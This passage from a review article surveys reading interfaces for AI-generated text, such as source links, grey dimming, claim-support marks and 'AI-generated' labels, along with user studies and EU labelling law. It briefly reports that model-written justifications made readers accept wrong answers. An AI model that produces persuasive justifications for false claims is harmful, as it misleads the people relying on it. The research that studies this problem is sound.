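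SymGen also doesn't prevent errors in the words around the numbers. For example, a correct 30-point margin could appear in a sentence about a narrow win. SymGen needs data with named fields, which a doctor's prose doesn't have. Its references may also make the text slightly less complete. When the model wrote obituaries of scientists from structured data, with two examples in the prompt, the versions with references left 6.8% of questions unanswered, compared with 5.5% for those without.

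Linking after the fact lets a separate search look for evidence against a claim as well as for it. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Attribution Gradients*, a successor to Traceable Text that appeared at the UIST conference in November 2026. Their tool works on generated answers that cite several scientific papers. A reader clicks a sentence to split it into claims, then picks a claim to see how many excerpts from the cited papers support or contradict it. Each excerpt opens in the original PDF with a generated explanation beside it. If the excerpt itself cites another study, the reader can often expand it to see what that study found.

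Fifteen graduate and medical students spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for a claim with the tool, which runs on GPT-5.1. They reviewed another claim with ChatDOC, a commercial program that answers questions about papers. After each task, they rewrote the claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average of 4.00 with the new tool and 2.87 with ChatDOC. Factual correctness was 4.13 with the new tool and 3.07 with ChatDOC. Eight participants included both supporting and contradicting evidence in a revision, six of them with the new tool.

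Participants opened excerpts in their source a median of 20 times in those ten minutes, but their task was to review evidence. The researchers retrieved some of the sources by hand, and the software is too slow for a public search tool. They planted no errors in the study, and Kambhamettu and colleagues don't establish how readers would react to an excerpt wrongly marked as supporting a claim. The tool draws its evidence from the papers cited in the answer and the studies those papers cite, so it can't correct for a one-sided choice of papers.

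### Omissions leave nothing to link

In the murmur example, the visible part of the summary describes the examination as mostly normal apart from the heart sound. The doctor had also recorded blood pressures of 148/74 and 136/74, and US guidelines class a first figure of 130 or more as high. Even if every link in the summary were accurate, a patient who read only the summary would not learn about these readings.

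Holding down the Option key could help readers find omissions, because the passages without a highlight are those that the summary left out or the model failed to match. This is the closest Traceable Text comes to marking omissions, but the view is off by default, and readers have to suspect a gap before they look for one. The study's questions tested contradictions and unsupported additions, not omissions, although two participants did find passages in a note that they wanted explained but that the summary hadn't covered.

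An omission can mislead even if every displayed word is an exact quotation. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) describe how one of them searched Google for how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. A generated answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35 and cited a web page. Lower down, another box quoted the same page, with the same figures. The rates seemed high, but the two boxes appeared to confirm each other.

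The page gave an even higher rate for women under 35, and all its figures were for women who had used assisted reproduction. Clinics often transfer more than one embryo, which has nothing to do with how age affects natural twinning. The numbers, quotation and source name were all accurate, so checking each number against the page would have found no errors. An "AI-generated" label would also have been accurate, but it would not have shown the searcher what was missing.

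The searcher found the problem by clicking through to the page, where the browser scrolled to the quoted figures and highlighted them, with the omitted ones nearby. In another search, for the right dose of folate in pregnancy, two quoted answers differed by a factor of ten, so she opened both pages and learned that the larger dose was for pregnancies at higher risk of a particular birth defect. Readers have a reason to look further when two answers disagree, but usually not when a single answer has a gap in it.

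From such cases, Glassman and colleagues argue that readers need to notice an AI system's choices, judge them and recover from the bad ones. Existing design guidelines often recommend easy ways to dismiss or correct a system's output, but these don't help someone who doesn't know that the system made a choice. Readers also need context to judge a choice, because whether an omitted detail matters depends on their purpose. Glassman and colleagues call an interface "AI-resilient" if it lets people notice and judge bad choices without going out of their way.

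Alternatively, another AI system could compare the summary with the source and list what is missing. Glassman and colleagues accept that this may catch more problems, but object that the checker also makes choices, which the reader then has to check. Their objection shows that a checker can't guarantee completeness, but one that listed half of the serious omissions would still leave readers better informed, provided they didn't take its list as complete.

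### Dimming the author's text

Glassman and colleagues name GP-TSM as the one design they believe fully meets their standard. It makes the same kind of choices as a summariser, but it shows them as shades of grey on the author's own words. Gu and colleagues produce the shading one paragraph at a time:

1. The software sends the paragraph to GPT-4 eight times, with the instruction to delete words that contribute little to its meaning, keep it readable and not add or change any words.
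2. GPT-4 sometimes rewords the text anyway. The software compares each answer with the original, restores the author's words and removes any new ones.
3. The software scores the eight shortened versions and keeps the best.
4. The best version goes back to step 1, and the cycle repeats until none of the eight answers deletes anything.
5. Words that GPT-4 cut in the first round get the lightest grey, words cut in later rounds get darker greys, and words that survive every round stay black.

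The score in step 3 is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

Q = (M + L + P + G) / 4

M measures how similar the shortened version is in meaning to the original paragraph. The software calculates it from vectors, much as Qlarify does. L is higher when the version's length is closer to 85% of the previous round's. P is higher when GPT-4 reworded the text less. G is GPT-4's own grade for the grammar, which can be 1, 0.5 or 0.

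A version with moderately bad grammar loses 0.125 from its score. Its similarity to the original would have to fall by 0.5 for M to lower the score as much, and deleting one "probably" from a long paragraph is unlikely to reduce similarity by nearly that amount. The score therefore penalizes bad grammar much more than the loss of a single qualification.

A sentence from one of Gu and colleagues' test passages shows how this could go wrong. In it, "this source" means the decay of organic matter in forests and soils, which warming speeds up. The cuts below are an illustration, not the system's actual output.

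| Stage | Remaining text | Shade of the words just cut |
|---|---|---|
| Author's sentence | Evidence is accumulating that carbon from this source is beginning to have global effects. | – |
| After round 1 | Evidence is accumulating that carbon is beginning to have global effects. | Lightest grey |
| After round 2 | Carbon is beginning to have global effects. | Darker grey |

If round 3 deleted nothing, the reader would see all 14 words, seven of them in black. The black words form a proper sentence, as the method intends, but it reads as a statement of fact about carbon in general, while the author wrote only that evidence was growing about one source of carbon.

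In the main experiment, 18 people read three passages of about 450 words from the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools, and answered four questions on each. They read one passage in plain text, one with GP-TSM and one with an older method that greys out the most frequent words. They took 8 minutes 7 seconds on average with GP-TSM, 9 minutes 15 seconds with plain text and 9 minutes 30 seconds with the older method. Their scores were significantly higher with GP-TSM than with plain text, and significantly lower with the older method.

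The older method greyed a similar share of the words, so the benefit came from GP-TSM's choice of which words to grey rather than from the amount of grey text. Grammar seems to be part of the reason. When participants compared GP-TSM with a version that ignored grammar, 15 of the 18 saw a difference, and all 15 preferred GP-TSM. One explained that the other version dimmed words such as "the" and "to", which carry little meaning but hold a sentence together.

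The time limit may explain part of the gain in scores. Participants had ten minutes per passage, and readers of plain text took 9 minutes 15 seconds on average, so some of them probably ran out of time. In a preliminary study with 18 other people, a person selected and corrected GPT-4's cuts. The time saved was similar (7.9 minutes against 9.3), and scores rose by about half a question out of four, which was not statistically significant.

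### Whether readers notice a bad cut

The case for GP-TSM is that it greys out phrases instead of deleting them, so a reader who thinks a phrase matters can still read it in context. Gu and colleagues cite a participant who complained that the software had dimmed some transition words, making it harder to follow the logic from one sentence to the next. They take the complaint as evidence that readers can notice and recover from choices they disagree with.

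This evidence is thin. One participant objected to some of the cuts, and nobody counted the bad cuts that readers missed. Moreover, 12 of the 18 participants valued GP-TSM because it let them skip words. One wrote that they could "easily skip over and ignore" the grey words, and another that they still understood everything when they did. A reader has to read a grey phrase to notice that it should have been black, but the design saves time by encouraging readers to skip grey text.

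One argument for GP-TSM is that people who skim plain text also skip words, and they can miss a qualification because they choose in a hurry. If GP-TSM usually chooses better than a hurried reader, skimmers will miss less with it, even if they never notice its mistakes. The test scores fit that explanation, but they don't show that readers are resilient to bad choices, because they may only reflect that most of GPT-4's choices were good.

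Eye tracking can show whether readers look at the grey words. Gu, Raymond and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?*, recorded where people's eyes rested on dimmed passages. But a glance at a grey word doesn't show that the reader considered whether it should be grey. A better test, modelled on the medical-note study, would dim a decisive qualification in some passages, leave it black in others, and ask readers a question whose answer depends on it. A third group, reading a generated summary that omitted the qualification, would show how much it helps to have the words on the screen.

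Although every word is the author's, readers could also mistake the dimming for the author's own emphasis, since authors use italics and bold type to show what they consider important. Two participants in the main experiment wanted an explanation of why some words were grey. Readers who quote only the black words would attribute a shortened sentence to the author without marking the cuts, as with the sentence about carbon.

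Small qualifications matter most in documents such as contracts. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, demonstrated GP-TSM to 22 legal professionals averaging 16.5 years in the profession. Nine worried that dimming could make them miss something critical. One mentioned "at least" and "at minimum", and another the difference between "must" and "may". A clause requiring "at least 30 days' notice" is still grammatical without its first two words, so a grammar check would not prevent the tool from dimming them. One lawyer called the tool "totally useless" because lawyers have to read every word.

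Even so, ten participants preferred GP-TSM to AI-generated summaries, and four preferred the summaries. Three of the ten were among those who worried about missing details. One said of generated summaries, "I don't know what got left out." These are opinions about a demonstration, so they don't show whether lawyers would catch a bad cut in practice. Two of the three interviewers had also helped to develop GP-TSM, which may have influenced the answers.

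One of the four who preferred summaries found the grey words hard to ignore and kept trying to read the whole text. That reader would have been well protected if the tool greyed out important words, but found reading harder with it than without it. Others disagreed about when to use GP-TSM. One would use it only to refresh their memory of a document they had already read in full, while another liked it because it was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading". If the tool dims "at least" in a clause, the second lawyer is in much greater danger of misreading it, because they have never read the clause undimmed.

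## Marking which generated claims are supported

Traceable Text showed readers which passage a generated claim came from, but they still had to judge whether the passage supported the claim. With a support mark, software makes that judgement for them. In experiments, such marks have both raised and lowered readers' trust, but neither change by itself shows that readers judged the claims any better.

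### How PaperTrail matches claims to papers

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for researchers who question a language model about a set of papers. Its three panels hold a draft to edit, a chat with the model, and a list of claims from the papers. When the reader clicks a claim in an answer, the tool highlights the matching claim from the papers and its evidence. Teal cards show relevant claims that the answer includes, and red cards show those it omits. A bar above the cards shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

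The software produces these marks in three stages:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, goes through the papers paragraph by paragraph and lists their claims. Each has to be a single checkable statement that makes sense out of context. The software then collects sentences that resemble each claim as possible evidence.
2. When the reader asks a question, the model answers it from the papers. A separate request to the model splits the answer into claims and evidence.
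3. The software finds paper claims that resemble the question, and the model narrows them down to the relevant ones. It then pairs claims in the answer with paper claims that mean the same. The software also flags evidence in the answer if its cosine similarity to the paper's evidence is below 0.55.

The red cards show omissions, which the source links in Qlarify and Traceable Text could not do. But the cards depend on how the model rates relevance to the question, so they can miss some omissions.

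Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested how well the model extracts claims, using 50 paragraphs from scientific papers and 50 biomedical abstracts, all with existing lists of claims. Precision is the share of extracted claims that match one on the list, and recall is the share of listed claims that the model found. Precision was 0.69 for the paragraphs and 0.63 for the abstracts, while recall was 0.62 and 0.88. The precision figures are probably too low, because the lists were incomplete and most of the unmatched claims from the abstracts turned out to be valid. The abstracts, where the model missed about one listed claim in eight, are the better test of recall because human annotators had marked their claims, whereas an older language model had written the claims for the paragraphs.

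These figures cover the extraction of claims, not the matching that decides whether a card turns teal or red. If extraction misses a claim in a paper, a correct statement in the answer can look unsupported. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that readers can't easily tell such a false alarm from a real error by the model.

### Lower trust, but no more editing

Twenty-six NASA researchers used PaperTrail for one writing task and a simpler interface for another. Each task was to edit a generated draft of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. In the simpler interface, as in many commercial chatbots, clicking a highlighted sentence in an answer showed the source passage.

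| Average | Source passages | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text. The researchers calculated reliance from the number of words that people changed:

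Reliance = 1 − D(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

Here x is the model's draft and y is the edited version. D is the fewest words one must add, delete or replace to turn x into y, and the denominator is the length of the longer version. Before counting, the software reduces words to their dictionary form and drops common ones such as "the", but keeps negations.

Suppose the draft is the single sentence "The base supports 36 people", but the paper describes a base for 50. The words that count are "base", "support", "36" and "people". Correcting the number replaces one of the four, so reliance is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Changing a correct 50 to a wrong 36 would also give 0.75. Someone who left the sentence alone would score 1, whether or not they had checked it.

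Correcting errors in a longer draft barely changes the score. If 180 words of a 300-word draft count toward the score, correcting five wrong numbers lowers it by less than 0.03, while rephrasing 50 words for style lowers it by 0.28. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people find errors without any visible effect on reliance. Nobody graded the finished texts, so the study doesn't show whether this happened.

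The fall in trust is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Participants may have trusted the model less because the marks exposed real errors, but some of the distrust may have been a reaction to false alarms or to red cards for omitted claims. A short answer will usually omit some relevant claims from four papers, and each omission produces a red card.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap between trust and editing. Learning a crowded interface may have taken time away from the draft. Some participants may have left the text alone because they expected PaperTrail to flag any problem. The marks may also have raised some participants' trust and lowered others', so that the effects on editing cancelled out on average. More generally, the researchers suspect that people fall back on quick judgements when checking is laborious, especially if they never find out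 whether their edits made the text more accurate.

More than half of the participants complained about time. They had about 20 minutes per task, and a new question took around 90 seconds to process. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another didn't believe everything the model wrote but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". The drafts were about papers the participants didn't know and weren't going to be published, so participants had little reason to act on their doubts. The time limit and low stakes help to explain why people edited little overall, but both were the same for the two interfaces, so they don't explain why those who trusted the model less edited no more. Half a point on a seven-point scale may also be too small a change in trust to affect how anyone works.

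People who trusted the model more also kept more of its text when they used the simpler interface (r = 0.57), but this correlation almost disappeared with PaperTrail (r = 0.06). The marks may have led people to decide what to keep case by case instead of following their general opinion of the model. That would be an improvement, but the evidence is one contrast among dozens of correlations in a small sample.

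Thirty-eight people finished the study, but the researchers excluded 12 of them, nearly a third. Some had spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the tools, some had typed gibberish, and others said the slow system had kept them from engaging with the information. The researchers decided whom to exclude without looking at the main results, which protects against choosing the data to fit a hypothesis. But people who give up on slow software are also likely to leave a draft as it is, so ordinary users of the tool may rely on generated text more than these averages suggest.

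Other research also suggests that trust and behaviour may diverge. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that people may accept wrong output to avoid responsibility for a decision, as well as because they trust the system too much. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks at how people work with a model as well as the result. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the researchers logged 77 people doing three tasks with a model whose output contained planted, plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the model most tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without understanding the task. They also accepted misinformation despite hesitating over it. A questionnaire might pick up that hesitation, but comparing the text before and after editing would not.

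### Coloured scores that raised trust

In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found that marks raised trust. They showed 104 IBM employees a question about which films Beyoncé had starred in, a source text adapted from Wikipedia, and an answer the researchers had written to be about half wrong. Participants rated the answer first without marks, then with factuality scores from 0 (red) to 1 (green) showing how well each part agreed with the source.

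The scores appeared as a background colour on the whole answer, as a colour only on parts scoring below 0.5, or as numbers with coloured underlines. Each version existed for phrases and for single terms. In a second experiment, another 104 employees saw an answer to either a medical or a human resources question. This time the researchers edited errors into a correct generated answer, and software scored each part by its similarity to the correct version.

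| Display | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first experiment | Ease of checking, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Colour on every phrase | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Colour on low-scoring phrases | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Number on every phrase | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Colour on every term | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
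| Colour on low-scoring terms | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Number on every term | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust was significantly higher with every display except the numbers on single terms in the second experiment. Three displays made checking feel significantly easier in the first experiment, but none did in the second, where colours or numbers on every term made it feel harder. Do and colleagues suspect that clutter was the cause, since the first answer had 10 marked terms and the one about human resources had 39. They recommend colouring every phrase. It is well established that participants liked this display best, but only the first experiment provides evidence that it makes checking easier.

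People trusted the system more with the marks, even though the answer was just as wrong as without them. They may have given the system credit for marking its mistakes, which would be sensible if the scores were as reliable in real use as in the experiment. But everyone saw the unmarked version first, so ratings could also have risen because participants had become familiar with the material or guessed that the marks were supposed to help.

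In the first experiment, 87 of the 104 participants rated the unmarked answer's accuracy at 4 or below. On average, their trust rose when they then saw the scores, while the trust of the other 17 fell. The second experiment had the same pattern. Do and colleagues see this as a sign that the scores help people adjust their trust in the right direction. Some of the change may be regression to the mean, though, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one next time.

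The pattern could still help explain why trust fell with PaperTrail. The IBM employees had a short source text beside a visibly poor answer, and most had noticed that something was wrong before they saw any marks. The NASA researchers had four long, unfamiliar papers and started with more trust in the model, so the marks were more likely to reveal problems they had missed. The questionnaires also differed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked about the language model alone, while Do and colleagues asked about "the AI system that generated the response", which participants may have taken to include the scoring.

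### When the score is wrong

Do and colleagues calculated the scores using the correct answer. A real tool has to estimate the scores and will sometimes get them wrong. The researchers warn that inaccurate scores could erode trust, and suggest showing ranges instead of precise numbers. Errors that readers don't notice seem more dangerous, because readers keep trusting the tool and accept wrong claims that are highlighted in green.

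Suppose a tool displays 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and its checker flags 8 of the wrong claims and 9 of the right ones. A reader who rejects every flagged claim and accepts the rest judges 89 claims correctly (81 right claims accepted and 8 wrong ones rejected), compared with 90 for a reader who accepts everything. The checker catches 80% of the errors and clears 90% of the right claims, but following it on every claim leaves the reader slightly worse off, unless accepting a wrong claim does more harm than rejecting a right one.

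The same marks are much more useful to a reader who treats a flag as a reason to check. If looking up the 17 flagged claims settles each of them, the reader makes 98 correct judgements and misses only the two unflagged errors. As models improve, the flags have to become more accurate too. If only 1 claim in 100 were wrong and the rate of false alarms stayed the same, the checker would flag about 10 correct claims for every error it caught, and readers might soon stop looking up flagged claims.

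Readers also need to know what a score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This*, interviewed eight people about chatbots that display their confidence in an answer. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it themselves. Several switched between meanings within one interview.

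In a later experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues compared confidence labels, percentages and several ways of showing sources. The indicators had a small effect on how participants first saw the answer, and none once they learned whether it was correct. Readers of a generated summary rarely find out whether each claim was right, so the first result matters more for reading tools. Participants were sceptical of answers to medical questions whatever indicator they saw. They only rated trust, accuracy and similar impressions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the indicators changed how anyone acted.

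### Measuring both kinds of error

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured overreliance and underreliance separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight two-choice factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know the proportion. An answer could come with a generated explanation, three source links, both or neither.

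The two error rates determine how often a reader ends up with the correct answer. If a is the share of the model's answers that are right, then

Correct = a × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − overreliance)

The last column of the table applies this formula to a model that is right 90% of the time, assuming readers would respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

| Answer shown with | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct, model right 50% of the time | Correct, model right 90% of the time |
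|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 32.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 21.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 26.6% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a good provenance cue should. In the experiment, sources alone gave the best overall result. With a model that is right more than about 57% of the time, readers would do better with both sources and explanations, because the benefit of accepting more right answers would outweigh the harm of accepting more wrong ones. That threshold is only a rough guide, since people would probably agree more often with a model they knew to be accurate.

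The error rates are unusually high because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the benefit may be smaller where links lead to poor evidence.

Participants opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time and accepted the wrong one nearly two-thirds of the time. Those who didn't open a source were correct 24.2% of the time. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may account for only part of the difference.

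Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had an inconsistent explanation, so differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. Unlike a factuality score, this kind of mark would let readers confirm the problem without leaving the page.

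A support mark can also be a generated explanation of why a claim is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, using answers that a model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding predators elsewhere had cut their raids on the nests of a rare grouse from 53% to 22%, but the false answer claimed a 35% rise in breeding success. Participants checked the answers using the full article, three paragraphs that a search program had picked out, or a generated explanation.

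People worked faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, and judged the answers about as accurately. The generated explanations also saved time, but people accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. This problem seemed worse for complex answers, and Irons and colleagues suggest that readers may need the full source for those. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, although for some wrong answers it explained the mistake instead. The result for generated explanations therefore applies mainly to those written to justify a claim, and a checker with neutral instructions might do less harm.

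Marks that signal doubt can make readers too distrustful. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

### Flagging what is new

InkSync, the editor that flags suggestions containing new information, avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require the model to judge whether that information is true. Laban and colleagues reasoned that a model may be unable to detect that its own addition is false, but can usually detect that it added something. A button beside each warning brings up suggested searches, 2.6 on average. Participants opened at least one search in 94% of their checks, and a check took 44 seconds on average.

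In the experiment on these warnings, 35 people customised sales emails for a fictional travel agency. The researchers altered the system so that about half of its suggestions contained errors. Participants left 23.4% of the inaccurate suggestions out of their emails without warnings, and 43.5% with warnings and the checking button. The share they accepted therefore fell from 76.6% to 56.5%, a reduction of about a quarter. This is smaller than the 44% reduction mentioned earlier, which comes from the paper's introduction.

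The task without warnings came first, so participants may have done better the second time partly because they had learned that the system made things up. Laban and colleagues also don't report how many accurate suggestions people rejected. The warning appears on both true and false additions, so it could have made people suspicious of all of them. The checking button makes this less likely, because a writer who looks up a true addition has a reason to keep it. But participants ran only about two checks for every six suggestions, and may have judged the rest by the warning alone.

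### Different kinds of support

Both PaperTrail's cards and InkSync's warnings divide text into two groups. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) argue that readers also need to know how a source supports a claim. They gave four commercial systems a report that listed the total revenue of Acme, an invented company, as $847.2 million, and asked for its quarterly revenue. One repeated the figure, another quoted it with some of the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth stated that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that the reader meant total revenue and not, for instance, revenue from one part of the business.

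Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling how each generated statement relates to its source. They use the sentence "The cat sat on the mat" to illustrate the differences between four kinds of relation, all of which would get the same mark if statements were simply labelled "supported."

| Question | Answer | Relation to the source |
|---|---|---|
| What did the cat sit on? | "The cat sat on the mat." | Direct quotation |
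| What did the cat sit on? | "It sat on the mat." | Partial paraphrase |
| Is the cat able to sit? | "Yes." | Deduction |
| Did an animal sit on the mat? | "Yes." | Deduction that assumes a cat is an animal |

Most readers would accept all of these answers without checking. The distinctions matter more for a question such as "Is Acme doing well?" The answer depends on which figures count as evidence and how much growth is enough, so two people could agree on every number in the report and still disagree about it. Labelling the model's answer as a judgement would prompt readers to check the reasoning as well as the figures.

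Matching each generated claim to a single source claim, as PaperTrail does, can make a true statement look unsupported when it depends on two papers. One of the Mars papers in the NASA study describes a base for 50 people, and another describes settlements for 36. A draft could correctly state that the first plan is for more people, but such a tool may find no match if neither paper makes the comparison. Researchers who compare papers need many statements of this kind, so a label such as "follows from two sources" would help them.

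Sarkar and colleagues haven't yet settled on a list of relations or tested one with readers. They plan to start with a long list from linguistics and philosophy, then keep only distinctions that annotators can apply consistently and readers can use. This may be difficult, because almost any inference depends on some unstated assumption. They also need to decide what counts as a single claim and how to label one that some passages support and others contradict.

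More labels would also give readers more to learn. PaperTrail's participants found its interface harder to use than plain source passages, and one called it cluttered on a small laptop screen. Labels for different kinds of support would probably work best if only the riskier inferences were marked from the start and the other labels stayed hidden until the reader asked for them. To test whether the detailed labels help, researchers could show readers sound and unsound inferences from the same source, and compare how many of each they accept with those labels and with a plain "supported" mark.

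## What a plain "AI-generated" label does, and where law requires one

An "AI-generated" label is the same on every claim, right or wrong, unlike a factuality score, which varies by claim. It is the easiest provenance cue to add, because nobody has to check the text first, and it is the one that the European Union and China now require in some cases.

### Trust, belief and persuasion

The evidence is most consistent for trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper about readers' suspicions on Amazon, cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants. The researchers preregistered them, recording their plans before collecting data. Disclosing the use of AI lowered trust because it made the work seem less legitimate. This happened whether or not participants already suspected that AI was involved.

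The same paper describes a study of computer-written news from before large language models. Readers rated articles more favourably when the researchers said a human had written them. But readers who didn't know the source sometimes found the computer-written versions more credible.

Lower trust helps readers only if they reject more false statements without also rejecting too many true ones. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that the label made people doubt true headlines as well. It did the same to headlines written by humans, so a tool that mislabels an author's own sentence could somewhat reduce the author's credibility. Altay and Gilardi attribute the doubt to people assuming that AI had done all the work. The label thus resembles the cue in the earlier example that arouses general suspicion.

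*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect even on perceived accuracy. Their participants read messages about public policies that were labelled as AI-generated, labelled as human-written or unlabelled. The messages moved participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this figure or participants' willingness to share the messages.

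Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so inattention can't explain the result. The AI label could still have had a small effect. If it had removed a tenth of the messages' influence, views would have shifted by about 8.8 points instead of 9.7, and many experiments are too small to detect that difference.

Other studies seem to contradict this one, but at least one of them measured how persuasive people judged arguments to be, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured how far people's views shifted. Someone may call an argument weak while moving towards its conclusion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author than when it named a human. The gap was especially large if the researchers presented the human as an expert.

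In a similar example from the survey, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought its source less competent, but they rated the advice itself as highly as before and were just as willing to use or share it. In another study, participants liked vaccine messages less when they were labeled as AI-generated than when they were attributed to a human authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control. In all these cases, asking people about the source would suggest that the label has a large effect, while measuring what they believe or intend to do might show no effect.

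A label's effect may also depend on the kind of text. Readers can weigh the reasons in a policy message regardless of who wrote it, but a headline usually just asserts something, so they have little to judge it by except where it came from. A summary is closer to a headline, because readers have to trust that it reflects what the author wrote. An origin label might therefore lower belief in summaries more than it lowers the influence of arguments. The evidence for this is indirect, since these experiments used headlines, arguments, advice and policy messages rather than summaries beside their sources. Readers with the source on the same page could also respond to the label by checking the summary against it, which readers who see only a headline can't do.

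### Disclaimers, repetition and wording

Many chatbots not only say that an answer is AI-generated but also warn that it may be wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo et al., 2024) compared such a disclaimer with other ways of helping people decide when to rely on a model's advice for multiple-choice questions and numerical estimates. The researchers produced the disclaimer by prompting the model to disclose its limitations, and they attached the same text to every piece of advice.

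Another version highlighted the words to which the model had given the lowest probability, as a measure of its uncertainty. Each answer had a reminder beside it of what the colours meant, but the researchers didn't tell participants how the software measured uncertainty. Highlighting differs from one answer to the next, so it can at least direct a reader's attention, but it is an imperfect guide because a model can give a high probability to a common misconception and a low one to an unusual but correct phrase.

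At best, a disclaimer that never changes makes people check more often, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this benefit may not last in long-term use. If someone reads 20 generated summaries a day and 1 in 100 contains an error, they see the label 7,300 times a year, and 7,227 of those summaries have no error. Someone who checks the first few dozen will probably find nothing wrong and may reasonably stop. An experiment that shows people a few labels in one session can't measure whether they would stop checking over time.

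Different wording could make the label more informative. If readers take "AI-generated" to mean that nobody was involved, as Altay and Gilardi suggest, the label is misleading on a summary that an editor has corrected. "AI-assisted" avoids this problem but is vague, since it covers both an article whose spelling a model corrected and one that a model drafted and a person skimmed. "Unverified", which Wikipedia put on generated summaries in a trial, describes whether the text has been checked instead of how it was produced. It gives readers a clearer reason to look at the source, and an editor could remove it after checking the text, when "AI-generated" would still be true.

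According to the law firm Freshfields, the first draft of an EU code on labelling would have had publishers distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The final version dropped this distinction and instead set detailed rules on what the label looks like and where it goes.

### What EU law requires for text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places separate duties on providers, which put an AI system on the market under their own name, and on deployers, which use one professionally. A company that builds a summariser into its own reading app can be both. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

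Providers must mark generated text in a form that software can read, and make available a way to detect the mark. The law exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the text they receive. Under the guidelines, spelling correction, light polishing and translation need no mark, but summaries do, as do paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning.

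The marking duty does not cover software that only reproduces or arranges existing content. This suggests that GP-TSM could shade an author's words without marking them as AI-generated. Extractive summaries are a harder case because every sentence in them already existed, but the guidelines list summaries among the outputs that need a mark and do not distinguish extractive summaries from abstractive ones.

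The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes how to make the marks. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. According to the Commission's page on the code, signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate.

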